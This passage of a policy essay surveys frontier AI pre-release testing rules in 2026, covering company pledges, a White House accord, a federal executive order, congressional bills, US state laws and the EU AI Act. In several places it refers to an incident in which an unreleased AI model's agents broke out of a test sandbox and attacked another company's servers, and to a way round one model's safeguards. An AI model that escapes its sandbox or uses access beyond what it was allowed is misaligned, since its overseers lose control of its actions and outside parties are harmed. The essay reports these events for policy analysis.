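Amodei's essay of 12 September is consistent with the February rewrite. Anthropic had given up on pausing alone, and he now asked the whole industry to slow down together. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make models safer, according to an Associated Press account in New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*.

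Anthropic promised to carry out one part of the plan without waiting for anyone else, by giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI, though critics thought the programme OpenAI announced in November fell well short of it.

Embedded evaluators see more than testers who only get remote access to a finished model, and they can start well before launch. But the pledge didn't give them the power to delay a release. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that companies can limit evaluators' access and drop their evaluations.

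Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made a second set of promises in the White House accord of 29 September, agreeing to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. The accord is voluntary, though the administration was considering turning it into binding rules.

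CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the signatories set when they met officials on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

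These controls are a sensible response to the break-outs of 2026, and the dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the published terms don't tie audits to releases or set a minimum length for them, and each company hires its own auditor. According to the Associated Press, the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the companies. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that ten House members from both parties urged Congress to act after the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that voluntary self-reporting and internal evaluations weren't enough.

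### The federal review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 brought the government into testing before release (full text in AGORA's unofficial copy, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop secret tests of models' cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.

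The order's 30 days of government testing are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The testing period comes before the first release to trusted partners, which for some models is weeks before the public launch, so the government may test a version that the developer later changes. The tests cover only hacking, which leaves out biological weapons and most questions about how a model behaves. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result and expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

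An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, a marketing news site, Trump delayed signing the order after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. Defense One reported the change under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed version. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

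*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, a week after OpenAI released Astra, according to CBS News (2026). OpenAI had put Astra through the review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes Altman as saying that taking part wasn't mandatory, "but we of course did it".

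He had good reason to say "of course", because ten days after the order the government had used export controls to bar all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which forced the company to suspend both models. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government acted after Amazon found what it considered a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

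The controls ended on 30 June. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes the conditions from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". OpenAI accepted a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 the same month but objected to such government access becoming the long-term default. Altman said he had no problem with extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers".

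In practice, the review was much less voluntary than the order suggests. A company can refuse, but it knows that the government recently froze a competitor's best products. That pressure may produce more testing than a weak law would, but it is unpredictable because no published rule specifies what result would lead to a freeze or how a developer could end one.

The same pressure can reduce testing elsewhere. Anthropic gave no reason for launching Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, but enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, offers a likely one. The White House's cyber office had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment on the report. If the report is right, the US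 government kept AISI, an experienced tester, from seeing the model before launch because it wanted to test first, and haste at Anthropic is a less likely explanation.

### Who would do the government's testing?

The American body set up to test frontier models is in poor condition. Officials renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026 and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since been acting director. CAISSI also stopped publishing its findings on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

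CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. That could happen even if, as others think, being closer to the president also brings the centre more attention and money.

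The NSA has far more resources and can use secret intelligence, but it both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money. The paper describes the added time and cost as manageable. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, since companies can't currently tell what would qualify them for early access.

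### The bills in Congress

Several bills would make testing compulsory, but none had become law by early December. The one with the clearest timetable is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. As the news site MeriTalk describes the bill, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or after changing it substantially. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

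If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This protects companies from officials who block a product by doing nothing, but it also makes the duty depend on the NSA's staffing. A single NSA team that took the full 30 days over each model could review about 12 a year. If developers submitted 20 new or substantially changed models in a year, up to eight could be released without a completed review, and more if the team used its extensions. By contrast, a drug stays off the American market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target date.

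Three other bills go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, then revised | Licensed independent organisations | Suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) |
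| MONITOR Act | Newly announced | Independent organisations | Withhold the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release, set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the original FRONTIER Act would scale a developer's audits to its revenue and resources. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment as well as public release, as Hashim and colleagues describe it. It would therefore cover models that a company uses but doesn't sell, like the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at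 once. That delay is long for this field, since OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to a model it classed as Critical in the 18 months before Astra's release.

A bill's definitions can also exclude dangerous incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. Lawyers could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once it reached another company's servers, but the bill still wouldn't cover the unreleased model. An exemption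 for testing is reasonable when a model attacks a simulated company, but it should not extend to attacks outside the sandbox.

Congress has also disagreed about whether a federal law should replace state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

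Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, but Trump can still veto what they pass. In September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

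### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require any particular test or set a minimum length for any test.

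The state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, which gives the companies' own promises some legal force. Any exceptions are part of the framework, so OpenAI would still be complying if it used its clause about careless rivals and met the conditions. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that fears fines therefore has some reason to promise less.

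The fine is at most $1 million per violation. The model in the earlier example, which earns $50 million a week, would earn that in about three and a half hours. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine would, especially with cautious customers.

Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview, covers the other states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but has a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting serious incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These check whether a developer complies with its duties rather than testing its models, so a developer that carefully followed a weak plan could pass. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal reporting of risks and protection for whistleblowers.

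### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these state laws by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The duty applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine developers began in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

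The Act gives few details about how to test. Most are in a Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its tests are adequate.

The Code asks developers to run lighter tests at points during development and a full assessment before they put a model on the market. They report the results to the Commission's AI Office, but they don't need its approval before release. The Code also expects outside evaluators to take part, unless the new model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none.

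The Code gives 20 business days as a guide to what counts as enough time to evaluate the most serious risks, so an outside tester who gets only eight days can't simply demand the other 12. The developer can argue that a shorter period was enough for that test, and the AI Office would have to decide whether it was. The figure is still useful because a developer that gives testers three days now has to explain why to a regulator that can fine it.

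The table compares the main duties that applied or were due to apply in December 2026.

| Duty | Who tests | Before what | For how long | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Release, and further development at Critical | No set time | OpenAI's leaders; the public sees a system card | More safeguards or no release, with an exception for careless rivals |
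| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Release and continued development | No set time | Anthropic's leaders; the public sees Risk Reports | More safeguards, but no promised pause without a significant lead |
| White House accord | An internal team and an external auditor | No set event | No set time | The company's board | No set penalty |
| Order of 2 June | Federal agencies | Release to trusted partners | At most 30 days | The government, which may share it with the developer | No set penalty, though the government has used export controls |
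| California's law | The developer, under its own framework | Release | No set time | The public sees a summary | A fine if the developer breaks its framework |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Sale in the EU | At least 20 business days as a guide | The EU's AI Office | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |

### Should review be mandatory?

The main argument for a mandatory review is that if every developer has to wait for the same tests, none loses customers to a rival by testing properly. The companies' own policies can't achieve this, because each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. Gottheimer presents his bill as a way to "win the race the right way", and Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge supports his case, since under a common rule no company would have to stop alone.

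The review would still delay release. At $50 million a week, a 30-day wait delays about $214 million in revenue for the developer. Users also wait longer for a better product, and defenders for a model that could find flaws in their software. Part of the wait may overlap with work the developer must do anyway, such as testing its safeguards. Giving selected defenders early access, as the June order proposes, reduces the harm further.

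Thirty days may also be too short for the hardest questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A government with a month could repeat the known tests and look into a few unexpected results. If it found signs of something like the July break-in, it would probably have to choose between stopping the release on weak evidence and allowing it.

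A more immediate difficulty is finding enough people to do the work. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, but CAISI has little capacity too. Testing methods are also unsettled. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations and is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act, even for simple jobs such as booking a flight. A law passed now could require tests that nobody yet knows how to do well. In California, where officials want mandatory audits, lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Congress could fund the testers first and make the review compulsory once they can handle it, though a lack of funding could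 also serve as an excuse for having no review.

Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate. If developers choose and pay their own licensed assessors, an assessor with a reputation for finding problems may lose business to a lenient one. To prevent this, a regulator could assign the assessors or pay them from a common fee. NDTV Profit reports that critics also accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of supporting rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. This concern is a good reason to apply the strictest duties only above a certain level of capability or spending, as several of these laws and bills do. Political capture is a separate danger. An agency that reports to the White House might approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's, and secret criteria would make this hard to detect.

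The last common objection is that a national rule can't bind developers in other countries. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has warned against fear-driven messaging that could cause countries to fall behind. By AISI's July estimate, closed models lead downloadable ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. If a 30-day review delayed every American model, that lead would shrink by a month and then stay the same, provided that developers kept working on their next models during the review.

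A country can also apply its rules to everything sold within its borders, as the EU does. This covers foreign companies that want customers there, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading an untested model from abroad. Foreign companies might also keep a model out of a strict market, which would leave users there with older products and regulators with less to examine.
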